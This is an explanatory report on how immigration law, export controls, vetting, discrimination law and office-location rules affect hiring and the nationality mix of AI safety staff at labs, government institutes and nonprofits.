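Labs can't easily investigate ties to a foreign government on their own. A week before the June letter, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to protect the most advanced models. The memorandum says these partnerships could include help with personnel vetting.

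Such help could also get around a legal obstacle in California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters. If an employer there hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character or background, state law requires the employer to explain the inquiry to them, get their written permission and offer them a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these duties can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to its subject.

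Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about access. They also suggest that Congress override the state's procedures for a few sensitive jobs. Both ideas would make vetting easier, but a researcher could lose a project without learning why, which would make a mistake hard to correct. A right of appeal to someone who can see the evidence would reduce this risk.

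### What discrimination law allows

A lab that worries about spies can't hire only Americans, because the Immigration and Nationality Act bans choosing staff by citizenship. The Act protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most green card holders. Green card holders can lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible.

This part of the Act does not cover visa holders. They have more protection against national origin discrimination, which federal law bans regardless of a person's immigration status. Section 1981, an older civil rights law, may also help them, since some courts have applied it to private employers that turn away non-citizens.

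Besides jobs for which a law or government contract requires citizenship, the main exceptions are:

- An employer may reject someone who can't get a security clearance that the job legally requires.
- It may choose a citizen over a non-citizen who is equally qualified.
- Employers with fewer than four employees are exempt from the Act's ban, so it doesn't cover the smallest nonprofits.

Export law fits awkwardly with anti-discrimination rules because it limits access without requiring employers to hire only citizens. A lab can keep a Chinese visa holder off a weapons test if it can't get the necessary licence, but it can't do the same to a Chinese-born American. It would also risk a discrimination claim if it rejected every Chinese applicant out of general suspicion.

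Labs can also face legal action for favouring foreign workers. In August 2026 OpenAI agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle allegations that it and a subsidiary had preferred temporary visa holders to US workers. The allegations, described in the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*, concerned recruitment for green card sponsorship, in which an employer normally has to show that no suitable US worker is available. The law firm Duane Morris warns that separate application channels or less accessible advertisements for such jobs may prompt investigations. Labs can still sponsor visas, but the settlement may make them slower and more cautious about green cards, which would keep some researchers under the deemed-export rule for longer.

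### The threat of new controls

The June controls applied to only two models, and the government has kept the option of using them again. According to Khawam and Schnabel, officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models, until the industry objected. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and cited past limits on foreign nationals' use of a technology as a precedent (Stan, 2026).

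Companies can't easily prepare because, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the administration had not published its framework for advanced models by mid-October. Letters like the one to Anthropic are normally confidential, so another lab could receive one without the public knowing. Foreign staff at any US lab face some risk that a dispute between their employer and the government will suddenly interrupt their work.

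### Whether restrictions prevent espionage

The security argument for restrictions is that foreign governments are trying to steal from the labs and an insider can do enormous damage. Someone who copies a model's weights can keep using them after the theft is discovered. *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (IANS, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that found more frequent and aggressive spying on AI companies. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told Congress in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

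Foreign staff at US labs became a subject of public argument after prosecutors charged a Saudi engineer at OpenAI in October with trying to record conversations secretly. The Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes an encrypted recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a television in an executive meeting room. Prosecutors later alleged that the engineer had been in contact with a Saudi royal (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). These are allegations, and the defence lawyer says the engineer "came to the US with a dream" (Combs, *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'*, 2026).

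The case only weakly supports rules like the June directive. *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the engineer had a green card. The deemed-export rule would therefore not have applied. Limits based on immigration status also don't restrict American insiders, and the Times found that corporate competitors were among those trying to steal secrets.

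Distillation can copy a model's abilities without help from an insider. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three US agencies warned in September that Chinese companies were using it on American models. Keeping a Chinese researcher out of a lab would not prevent this.

The labs have responded partly by hiring security specialists. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work between January and mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI has also recruited from US intelligence, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). These teams can watch for suspicious behaviour by any employee.

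### Whether restrictions drive researchers abroad

Opponents of broad restrictions fear that researchers will leave the US or never come. Khawam and Schnabel note that China recruits through state programmes and has approached leading researchers with no ties to the country. This shows that researchers have alternatives, but Khawam and Schnabel give no figures for people who left the US because of access rules. The June controls ended too quickly to provide much evidence either.

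A ban on foreign nationals would probably affect fewer of the labs' engineers than an article on the legal site Lawfare claims. The article argues that most would be locked out of their labs' best models, but it relies on the share of staff born abroad, and many of those people are citizens or green card holders. The loss could still be severe for a small team of specialists. If two of the five people testing a lab's models for biological risks were on visas, an overnight ban just before a release would remove 40% of the team.

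Some people in the industry would rather change foreign employees' legal status than restrict their access. In April Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, called for a faster route to citizenship for foreign AI workers. Faster citizenship would remove the export-control problem and help labs keep their staff, but it would make individual vetting more important, because becoming a citizen doesn't remove family ties or pressure from abroad.

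The evidence supports strict limits on who can copy weights or run the most dangerous tests, with vetting for both Americans and foreigners. It gives much less support to barring every foreign person from a model. Such a ban would remove many useful safety researchers and still not exclude the kind of insider that prosecutors describe at OpenAI.

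## How far does the work require living in the Bay Area, London or Washington?

Most safety jobs at frontier labs and government institutes require living near an office, usually in the San Francisco Bay Area, London or Washington. Nonprofits are more flexible. An 80,000 Hours list of 45 AI safety and policy employers includes 16 that hire from anywhere in the world for at least some jobs. For someone who can't get an American visa, London is often the best alternative, because British work visas have no lottery and cost far less than the $103,265 H-1B fee that DHS has proposed.

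### Where the jobs are

There is no complete count of AI safety jobs by city. The 80,000 Hours list tags each employer with the regions where it hires, and an employer can have several tags:

| Region | Employers with this tag, out of 45 |
|---|---|
| US West Coast | 22 |
| Remote, worldwide | 16 |
| US East Coast | 15 |
| UK | 11 |
| Europe outside the UK | 6 |
| Asia | 0 |

These figures count employers, so Anthropic, with 39 open safety, policy and security jobs, has the same weight as a nonprofit with two. Some tags are wrong or incomplete. ERA runs a fellowship in Cambridge but has the tag for Europe outside the UK, and Google DeepMind has only the UK tag although it also employs safety researchers in California. Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, has an Asia tag but is not among the 45 because 80,000 Hours files it under relations between China and the West.

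The available counts of job openings by city are older. In *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, an undated discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter found that 61 of the 112 AI safety and policy jobs then on the 80,000 Hours board were in San Francisco and 16 were in London. The other 35 included remote jobs and presumably those in Washington.

A 2024 copy of the 80,000 Hours job board lists 164 jobs in Washington, 134 in the Bay Area and 106 in London. Another 106 were open to remote staff worldwide. But only 264 of the board's 897 jobs concerned AI, and Washington's lead is probably due in large part to other subjects, such as pandemic preparedness and nuclear security. The older count is therefore a better guide to AI safety jobs, although it is smaller and has no separate figure for Washington.

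In *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, 80,000 Hours notes that it works closely with other nonprofits and that its job board may miss good jobs in companies and governments. In July 2026, it announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that the board would drop mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. Any city's share of all listings may therefore have changed since then, even if the locations of AI jobs did not.

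London looks more important in government hiring. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) covers three years of AI postings from the same board. Of the 386 postings by public institutions, 215 came from UK AISI. Postings are an imperfect measure of hiring, since an employer can advertise one job twice or hire several people through one advertisement. But AISI's share is large enough that it was probably the biggest public recruiter in the field over that period.

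Washington and London matter more in AI safety than in the AI industry generally. *AI Engineering* (2026), an April snapshot by a job-board company, found that 48% of AI engineering jobs with an identifiable location were in the Bay Area. Site Selection's *Bay Area Bonanza* ranks cities by how many of the 500 most valuable AI companies they have. San Francisco is first with 70 and New York is second with 44, while Washington is not in the top ten. Much of the safety work in Washington depends on being near the federal government, but few AI companies need to be near it.

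### Where the research papers come from

Safety papers come from many more places than job advertisements do. ETO's *AI safety*, a page from a research data project at Georgetown University, counts English-language papers from 2019 to 2024 by the countries of their authors' organisations. The US had 21%, China 12%, Germany 5%, and the UK and India 4% each. In a smaller group of much more heavily cited papers, the US had 30%, China 16% and the UK 6%.

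Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh produced the most papers, 646, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588. The top ten included two Bay Area universities, Stanford and Berkeley, and no London institutions.

ETO measures something much broader than the work most safety employers do. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that a machine learning model picks out anything close to AI safety and sometimes makes mistakes. The count excludes unpublished research and papers published only in Chinese. The German engineering company Bosch is among its ten most productive companies, but Anthropic and OpenAI are not, probably in part because they publish much of their safety research on their own websites.

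The figures are also unreliable for tracking trends. ETO's previous edition gave the US 30% of about 45,000 papers from 2018 to 2023, or about 13,500. The newer edition covers a later period, when the field was growing quickly, yet it gives the US only 11,829. ETO must have changed its data or method, so the drop from 30% to 21% doesn't mean that safety research moved out of the country. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* once put the US share of the most cited papers at 58%, and comparisons with that figure need the same caution.

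These numbers are all based on authors' employers, not their nationality, so a Chinese citizen at Carnegie Mellon counts towards the American total. ETO's column headings confuse the two by mentioning "author nationality".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a large policy document reviewing the evidence on AI risks, had a similarly dispersed team of 33 writers. Only three listed a Bay Area institution (two at Stanford and one at Berkeley), while about a third listed a British one. Others worked in Montreal, Tübingen and Toronto. None listed a frontier lab, so their locations are better evidence of where independent experts work than of where the whole field does.

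Papers are so spread out in large part because many come from universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) looked at generative AI papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, and divided credit for each paper among the authors' institutions. By that count, the universities in the study produced 438 papers and the companies 255. A researcher who is happy in academia can therefore choose among many more cities than one who wants to study a lab's unreleased models.

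### How often staff have to be in the office

The rules differ even between labs in the same city:

| Employer | Main places for safety work | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | San Francisco, London | At least 25% of the time, more for some jobs |
| OpenAI | San Francisco, some in London | Three days a week for most advertised jobs |
| Google DeepMind | London, Bay Area | Usually three days a week |
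| CAISSI | Washington, San Francisco | In person, with few exceptions |
| UK AISI | London | Part of the week, with six other British cities available |
| METR | Berkeley | Prefers Berkeley for technical staff and requires it for operations |
| FAR AI | Berkeley | Some jobs remote |
| Epoch AI | No fixed city | Remote |

Anthropic's office attendance rule, repeated in its job advertisement for an *Immigration Coordinator* in San Francisco or New York, works out at about five working days a month. The advertisement doesn't specify whether staff can do those days in a single week. Anyone who hopes to live several hours away should ask before accepting an offer.

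OpenAI is stricter, requiring three days a week in San Francisco for both a technical job (*Researcher, Multimodal Safety*) and a non-technical one (*Research Communications Manager, Safety*).

A low attendance requirement doesn't remove the need for a visa. A Canadian who lives in Vancouver and works in Anthropic's San Francisco office one week a month needs American work authorisation for that week. A French researcher can't commute from Paris to a London lab without a British work visa.

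AISI lets staff use government offices in Birmingham, Bristol, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh and Salford, where housing is much cheaper than in London. It also allows occasional remote work abroad, but staff can't work permanently from another country. CAISSI makes few exceptions to in-person work, and these may help outside collaborators more than employees.

Among nonprofits and funders, location often depends on the subject of the work. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, has its headquarters in San Francisco but bases its US government specialists around Washington. For one job there, it has offered to sponsor work authorisation for eligible candidates. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit, prefers its summer fellows to come to London, but at least one has worked entirely remotely.

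### Which labs have safety teams outside the US

London has by far the strongest group of lab safety teams outside the US. Google DeepMind has its headquarters there and does much of its safety research there. Anthropic has an Alignment Science team in London that has recruited for work on AI control, which means methods that keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. OpenAI has also advertised a safety data scientist job in London, though it has more to do with the misuse of OpenAI's products than with fundamental alignment research.

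An office abroad doesn't necessarily have a safety team. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training* describes a Zurich team that develops new models, mainly ones that understand images and other media. OpenAI's *Researcher, Training* is a similar job in London. Someone who takes such a job hoping to move into safety later should ask whether the company allows transfers between teams and whether the safety team would want them to move to another country.

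Smaller model developers may be more flexible. Inference Jobs' *AI Safety Jobs in Islington, England, United Kingdom* lists a remote job at Cohere, a Canadian company, on the safety of AI agents. The job is open to people across North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Job aggregators sometimes get locations wrong, so it's worth checking them on the employer's site.

### British work visas

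Britain was already the second choice of many AI researchers before the recent American restrictions. In GovAI's *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*, an older survey of more than 500 people who publish at leading machine learning conferences, nearly 60% of those outside the US put their chance of moving there within three years above one in four. The equivalent figures were 35% for Britain, 28% for Canada and 10% for China. These are expectations, and many of those people will have stayed where they were.

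Three British visas suit most safety researchers. The approximate costs below cover the whole stay and include the health surcharge of £1,035 a year, which gives access to the National Health Service.

| | Skilled Worker | Global Talent | High Potential Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job offer | Required, from a licensed sponsor | Not required | Not required |
| Minimum salary | Usually £41,700 or the going rate for the job, whichever is higher | None | None |
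| Length | Up to five years, renewable | Up to five years, renewable | Two years, or three with a PhD; not renewable |
| Cost to the applicant | £6,800 for five years | £6,000 for five years | £3,200 for two years |
| Usual decision time from abroad | Three weeks | Up to eight weeks for the endorsement, then three for the visa | Three weeks |
| Changing employer | New application | Free to change | Free to change |

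The **Skilled Worker** visa is the ordinary visa for someone with a job offer. The job has to be at graduate level, and the going rate for software developers is well above the £41,700 salary threshold. Recent graduates and some people with PhDs can qualify on less. The threshold rarely matters for lab researchers, but a small charity offering £35,000 for a junior operations job may be unable to sponsor anyone.

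The employer also pays about £1,320 for each year of the visa if it is a large company, or £480 if it is a small one or a charity. A five-year visa at a large lab costs the worker and the employer less than £15,000 combined. An employer without a sponsor licence has to get one first, which can add a couple of months. To change jobs, the worker needs a new sponsor and a new application, but never has to enter a lottery.

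Britain's **Global Talent visa** is for leaders, or potential leaders, in research or digital technology. Applicants without a major prize need an endorsement. Tech Nation assesses people in digital technology, while bodies such as the Royal Society and UK Research and Innovation handle research. Publications, open-source software and strong references help. Visa holders can move from a lab to a nonprofit, or work independently on a grant, without asking the Home Office. Tech Nation's job board for this visa has listed Anthropic's London alignment job.

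The **High Potential Individual** visa is for people who graduated within the past five years from a leading university outside Britain. The government publishes a list of eligible universities for each year and accepts up to 8,000 applications annually. A graduate of a listed American university could move to London, do a short fellowship and then apply to AISI or a lab. The visa can't be renewed, so holders should start looking for a Skilled Worker sponsor or preparing a Global Talent application well before it expires.

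For a new graduate who might try several employers, the freedom to change jobs often matters more than a longer visa. Someone on a Skilled Worker visa who loses their job normally has about 60 days to find another sponsor, whereas someone on a Global Talent visa can stay and keep looking.

The Home Office often raises immigration fees, and families pay most of them for each person. Britain also has fewer large AI companies to move between than California. Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) argues that the UK can attract AI talent better than other middle powers, but that limited access to capital still holds it back.

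### How remote work from another country works

An organisation that wants to pay someone in a country where it has no office normally does it in one of three ways:

- **Contract.** The researcher works as a self-employed contractor, sends invoices and pays their own tax and insurance. This is quick to arrange. If the organisation sets the person's hours and supervises them like an employee, though, the local authorities may decide that they are one and demand unpaid tax.
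- **Employer of record.** A company in the researcher's country becomes the legal employer and runs the payroll, while the safety organisation directs the work. The researcher gets local employment rights, and the organisation typically pays several hundred dollars a month for the service.
- **Grant.** A funder pays for a project that the researcher directs. Grants suit independent work but rarely come with benefits or employment rights, and tax treatment varies by country.

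None of these arrangements requires an American or British visa if the person does the work in their home country, but they don't help much with getting one later. For example, time with an employer of record normally doesn't count towards the year of employment that an L-1 transfer requires.

Remote staff can do a lot of safety research, such as experimenting on models with downloadable weights, studying public versions of the leading models, analysing policy or forecasting AI progress. They are unlikely to get access to a lab's raw weights or to classified material, which employers usually keep on secure systems or in secure buildings. The export rules still apply to remote work, since sending controlled technology to someone abroad is an ordinary export and can require a licence.

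Some remote jobs also involve travel that not everyone can do. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* listing is for a remote job in Britain, but the company expects regular visits to San Francisco. A British citizen can usually go there for meetings without a visa, but a Nigerian citizen living in London might be unable to make the trips because of the American entry ban.

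Time zones rule out other candidates. A recent 80,000 Hours advertisement for a recruiting job listed London, the Bay Area and Washington as preferred locations but allowed remote work for people who could overlap with a few hours of the British or American working day. That is easy from Cape Town, which is one or two hours ahead of London, but difficult from Sydney.

The Safe AI Forum, a remote nonprofit, offered to pay candidates for work tests only if their location allowed it, according to Harsimran's advertisement *The Safe AI Forum is hiring an Operations Associate*.

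Counts of remote vacancies can overstate how much AI safety work is available remotely. AI Safety Careers' *Remote AI Safety Jobs* lists 97 vacancies, but they include hourly work such as labelling legal data to improve xAI's models, which has little to do with safety research and is unlikely to lead to it.

### Smaller centres

A researcher who doesn't want to live in any of the three main cities, or can't, still has some real employers to choose from:

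| City | Employers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal | Mila, LawZero | Few large employers outside research |
| Paris | SaferAI, Inria | Policy jobs often need French |
| Zurich | ETH Zurich, lab offices | Permit quotas for most non-Europeans; many lab jobs are not in safety |
| Berlin | KIRA Center and other think tanks | Small teams, mostly in policy |
| Singapore | Universities, the national institute, Singapore AI Safety Hub | Points test for most work passes |
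| Beijing | Concordia AI, Tsinghua University, state research bodies | Many jobs need Chinese |
| Cape Town | University of Cape Town, Research ICT Africa | Few vacancies and little local funding |

Montreal is probably the strongest of these for technical research. Mila is one of the world's largest academic centres for deep learning, and its founder, Yoshua Bengio, also started LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that tries to build AI systems that are safe by design.

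In continental Europe the employers are more scattered. A technical researcher might prefer the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen to anything in Berlin, while a policy analyst would probably prefer Berlin. EU citizens can move between Paris, Berlin and Tübingen without a permit. Others with a well-paid graduate job can often use the EU Blue Card in France and Germany.

Singapore is a meeting place for researchers from China and the West. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists contributors from UK AISI, the EU AI Office, Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese state academy and the Japanese and Korean safety institutes, and several from the Singapore AI Safety Hub. Such meetings are useful for anyone who works on international agreements, but people can take part without working in Singapore.

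Beijing has far more research than you would guess from the job boards. Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences together produced over 1,000 of the papers that ETO counted, though an author can belong to both. Concordia AI had one open job on the 80,000 Hours list. A Chinese researcher in Berkeley who looks only at English-language boards will miss most opportunities at home.

African safety research is a small field with strong links abroad. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors in South Africa and Ghana as well as at Oxford, Cambridge and the University of Luxembourg. A newcomer in Cape Town may find a remote job with a foreign nonprofit or a joint project with a foreign university more easily than a local vacancy.

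Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up AI safety institutes since 2024, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, and more government jobs may follow. New institutes mostly help people who already live in those countries, who could do government safety work without emigrating.

### Whether being near other researchers helps

The usual argument for moving, which has some merit, is that people in Berkeley or London hear about ideas and jobs sooner. Zurek notes that employers fill many positions without advertising them, and 80,000 Hours often hears from organisations that want experienced people but may never post the job. Shared offices such as Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, put staff from different organisations in the same building, where they can meet over lunch.

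It's hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the place. Ambitious people move to Berkeley, and many move because they already have an offer. Comparing their careers with those of people who stayed in Warsaw or Lagos would exaggerate the effect of moving. No good study of AI safety researchers separates that effect from these existing differences, so the best evidence comes from other fields.

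Christian Catalini's *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (2018) studied a science campus in Paris where asbestos removal forced laboratories to move, for reasons unrelated to their research. Laboratories that became neighbours were about 3.5 times as likely to collaborate. The effect came mainly from pairs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other, which suggests that newcomers gain more from proximity than people who already know the field.

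Junior staff may also learn more in an office. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large American company. Engineers who sat near their teammates received about a fifth more comments on their code, but the senior engineers among them wrote less code because they spent time helping others. An experienced researcher may therefore get less of their own work done in an office full of beginners.

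Other evidence suggests that established collaborations survive distance well. *Superstar Extinction* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, 2010) measured the output of researchers after a co-author who was a leading life scientist died unexpectedly. Their output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8%. The loss depended more on how close the two scientists' research topics were than on whether they had worked in the same place.

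Not everyone needs to be in the office all week, either. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Nicholas Bloom, Ruobing Han and James Liang, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,612 staff at a Chinese travel company. Staff who worked from home two days a week were a third less likely to resign, with no harm to their performance reviews or promotions. The experiment compared three office days a week with five, so it supports OpenAI's schedule more than it supports fully remote work.

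Applied to AI safety, these studies favour spending time in a hub early in a career, when someone has few contacts and needs a lot of feedback. Three months in Berkeley or London may provide much of the benefit without a permanent move. A researcher who already has good collaborators and a publication record has less to gain.

### What the move costs

Pay bands give some idea of what employers think a city is worth. The 80,000 Hours recruiting job offers these salaries:

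| Location | Salary |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | $136,000–176,000 |
| Washington | $119,000–155,000 |
| Elsewhere in the US, remote | $104,000–135,000 |
| London | £84,000–109,000 |
| Remote outside the US | £72,000–94,000 |

At the bottom of the range, someone who moves to San Francisco from elsewhere in the US gains $32,000 a year. If tax takes 35% to 40% of that, about $1,700 a month is left. The move pays for itself only if rent and other costs rise by less than that. A single person in a shared house might manage it, but a couple who need childcare and a bigger home for their children probably wouldn't.

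The London premium is smaller, at £12,000 a year, or about £580 a month after British tax. That may not cover the difference in rent between London and a cheaper British city. A South African who can do the job from Cape Town for £72,000 would almost certainly live better there than in London on £84,000.

Lab researchers usually earn enough to cover Bay Area rents. Postdocs and junior nonprofit staff tend to gain the most from being near other researchers but are the least able to afford it, so free housing or a travel grant can matter more to them than a slightly higher salary.

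## How do these rules shape the nationality of each sector's safety staff?

CAISSI employs only citizens because its rules require it. Such rules also clearly affect the nationalities of staff in the British civil service. At labs, nonprofits and universities, they probably reduce the share of foreign staff or move foreigners from one kind of employer to another, but pay, recruitment and personal preference seem to matter at least as much. The size of the effect is unknown, because no frontier lab publishes the nationalities of its safety staff.

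### Nationality figures for safety employers

Khawam and Schnabel point out that company-level figures are not public for the labs' AI researchers in general either. The labs' visa filings with the Department of Labor cover only some foreign staff, and the job titles in them, such as "research engineer", rarely show whether a job concerns safety.

In March 2026 a minister told Parliament that 55 staff at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), held visas (Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026)). The department had 3,615 people on its payroll in February (DSIT, 2026), so visa holders made up about 1.5% of them. Even if all 55 worked at AISI, they would be just over a quarter of its roughly 200 staff, and the real share could be far lower.

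That figure is an upper limit on visa holders, but the number of foreign staff could be higher, because the 55 exclude Europeans with status under the EU Settlement Scheme and probably people with indefinite leave to remain. According to an earlier answer on Parallel Parliament, only 18 civil servants in the department were on Skilled Worker visas, plus seven whose transfer from the Cabinet Office was still being processed. Most of the 55 therefore seem to have had other kinds of visa, such as Global Talent or a partner's visa, so counting only the people an employer sponsors would miss much of its foreign staff.

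The nationality rules affect who works at the Cabinet Office. Its 39 civil servants on Skilled Worker visas all came from six Commonwealth countries: Australia, India, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria and Pakistan (Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026)). Commonwealth citizens can take most civil service jobs. This pattern is unlikely to be due only to the large number of skilled migrants who come to Britain from the Commonwealth. If four in five suitable visa holders were Commonwealth citizens, the chance of picking 39 at random and getting only Commonwealth citizens would be 0.8^39, or about 1 in 6,000.

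Departments focused on security seem to employ even fewer visa holders. The Ministry of Defence, which has many times more civil servants than the science department, had nine on Skilled Worker visas in February (Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence*, 2026).

A breakdown of the science department's 55 visa holders by country would be more useful than any of these totals. AISI's technical staff are largely free of the nationality rules, so comparing them with its other staff would come close to isolating the rules' effect. The annual civil service survey is a poor substitute. *Quality and Methodology Information for Civil Service Statistics 2026* lists "national identity" among the details it collects, but this is how people describe themselves, for example as Scottish or British, and can differ from their citizenship.

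The best figure for people entering the field comes from MATS, a training programme in Berkeley and London, which describes roughly half of its fellows as international. Because the programme runs in two countries, it is unclear whether "international" includes, for example, a British fellow in London.

MATS is large enough for its intake to affect the field's mix of nationalities. It reports that it has trained 446 fellows in four years and that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. If half of the fellows were international, and that half was as likely as the rest to take these jobs, about 180 of them now work in the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers that year, so international MATS alumni might make up a sixth of it. The 80% may be too high, because the MATS alumni survey was voluntary and drew replies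 mainly from engaged and successful alumni.

A survey of the field could provide better data fairly cheaply. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the results of one that covered the demographics and personality of about 125 alignment researchers. Anyone who runs another should ask about citizenship, permanent residence and birthplace separately, because the rules treat them very differently.

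### Where AI researchers in general come from

Much more is known about AI researchers as a whole. The most quoted figure is that 70% of leading AI researchers in the US are foreign-born or foreign-educated. *Voices of Innovation*, a July 2023 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is the source. CSET listed the 100 US-based authors with the most AI papers between 2010 and 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, a measure that combines the two. The lists overlapped, so they contained 217 people in total. CSET then searched CVs, LinkedIn profiles and other public sources for signs that each person was born or had studied abroad.

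Fifty of the 217 came from China, 14 from India, 10 from the UK and nine from Taiwan. When CSET checked in September 2022, 87% of the foreign-born or foreign-educated group still had a US affiliation.

The 70% figure doesn't measure how many of these people need a visa. CSET made no claims about immigration status, and its definition could include an American who took a doctorate at Oxford. Many of the others will have become citizens or permanent residents. If half of the 70% were now citizens, a citizens-only agency would still exclude 35% of leading researchers.

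The newest international data are from Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. They used AI tools to trace more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the most important in machine learning. They treated the country of a person's first degree as the country of origin:

| | 2022 | 2025 |
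|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the US | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-educated researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |

Only 13% of the 2025 authors had a first degree from the US. In a separate count, The Economist also found that China's share of authors' first degrees rose from 29% in 2019 to about half in 2025. The 2022 edition had a much smaller sample, but the changes are too large to be explained by that alone.

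Among authors who work in the US, the Chinese-educated share rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. In 2022 it was 38%, against 37% for people with American first degrees, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*, which reported on the earlier edition, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. So about 63% of top researchers in the US that year had taken their first degrees outside the US, which is close to CSET's figure despite the different method. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* also shows that the share from all countries other than the US and China fell from 42% in 2019 to 25% in 2022.

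Doctoral data record citizenship directly. Non-citizens were nearly half of AI-relevant PhD graduates in the US according to the Biden White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), and a majority according to *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025). The two sources probably define AI-related fields differently, and "about half" is a fair summary.

### Why safety staff may be different

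Safety is such a small part of AI research that its mix of nationalities could be quite different from that of AI researchers overall. An estimated 1,100 people worked in safety in 2025, equal to about 4% of the number of authors at a single NeurIPS conference. Even if none of them were Chinese, the nationality figures for AI researchers would barely change.

Many safety staff enter through English-speaking networks, such as MATS, LessWrong, the 80,000 Hours job board and university groups in Britain and America. An excellent machine learning researcher at Tsinghua may never meet anyone from these networks, while an Australian philosophy student with no machine learning papers may know several people who work in safety. The safety field therefore probably has a smaller share of people from China than AI research does, and a larger share from Britain, Canada, Australia and western Europe.

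The jobs differ too, because nearly half of the field, about 500 people, did non-technical work in 2025, and conference papers provide very little information about policy analysts or operations managers. CSET's leading researchers were much older than most safety staff, and most were late in their careers or retired. Only 28% of applicants to one recent MATS round were at doctoral level (MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*), so the PhD figures cover only a minority of newcomers.

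Labs can also differ greatly from the conference figures. *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Washington Post article by Ma, gives two examples. The Economist found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 model had at least one Chinese degree, far below the roughly 42% of US-based NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree. But according to a leaked list, half of the first team at Meta's superintelligence lab came from China. These figures mostly cover people who build models, and a safety team at the same company could have a different mix.

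The export rules on weapons-related tests are one reason to expect fewer Chinese visa holders on biological and chemical testing teams than on teams that train models or study how they reason.

### How a rule changes a workforce

Suppose an employer wants to hire 100 people, of whom 60 are non-citizens. A citizens-only agency can hire only the other 40. A lab that hires all 40 citizens but only 70% of the non-citizens gets 42 non-citizens, who make up about 51% of its 82 new staff.

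More generally, if *p* is the share of non-citizens among the people an employer wants, and *s* is the share of those non-citizens it manages to hire, then their share of its new staff is *ps* / (*ps* + 1 − *p*). All the numbers in this table are illustrative:

| Non-citizens among wanted applicants | All hired | 70% hired | 20% hired | None hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 51% | 23% | 0% |
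| 40% | 40% | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 0% |

The 70% column might describe a rich lab that can try the H-1B lottery several times and pay for O-1A petitions. The 20% column is closer to a small nonprofit that isn't exempt from the lottery and couldn't afford a six-figure fee. Visa rules can therefore give two employers on the same street very different workforces, even if both want to hire the same people.

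A lab can lose many foreign candidates without looking much less international. In the first row, it loses 30% of the non-citizens it wants, but their share of its staff falls by only nine points. The loss is clearer in the headcount, since the lab has hired 82 people instead of 100. If it filled the other 18 positions with citizens, the non-citizen share would drop further, to 42%.

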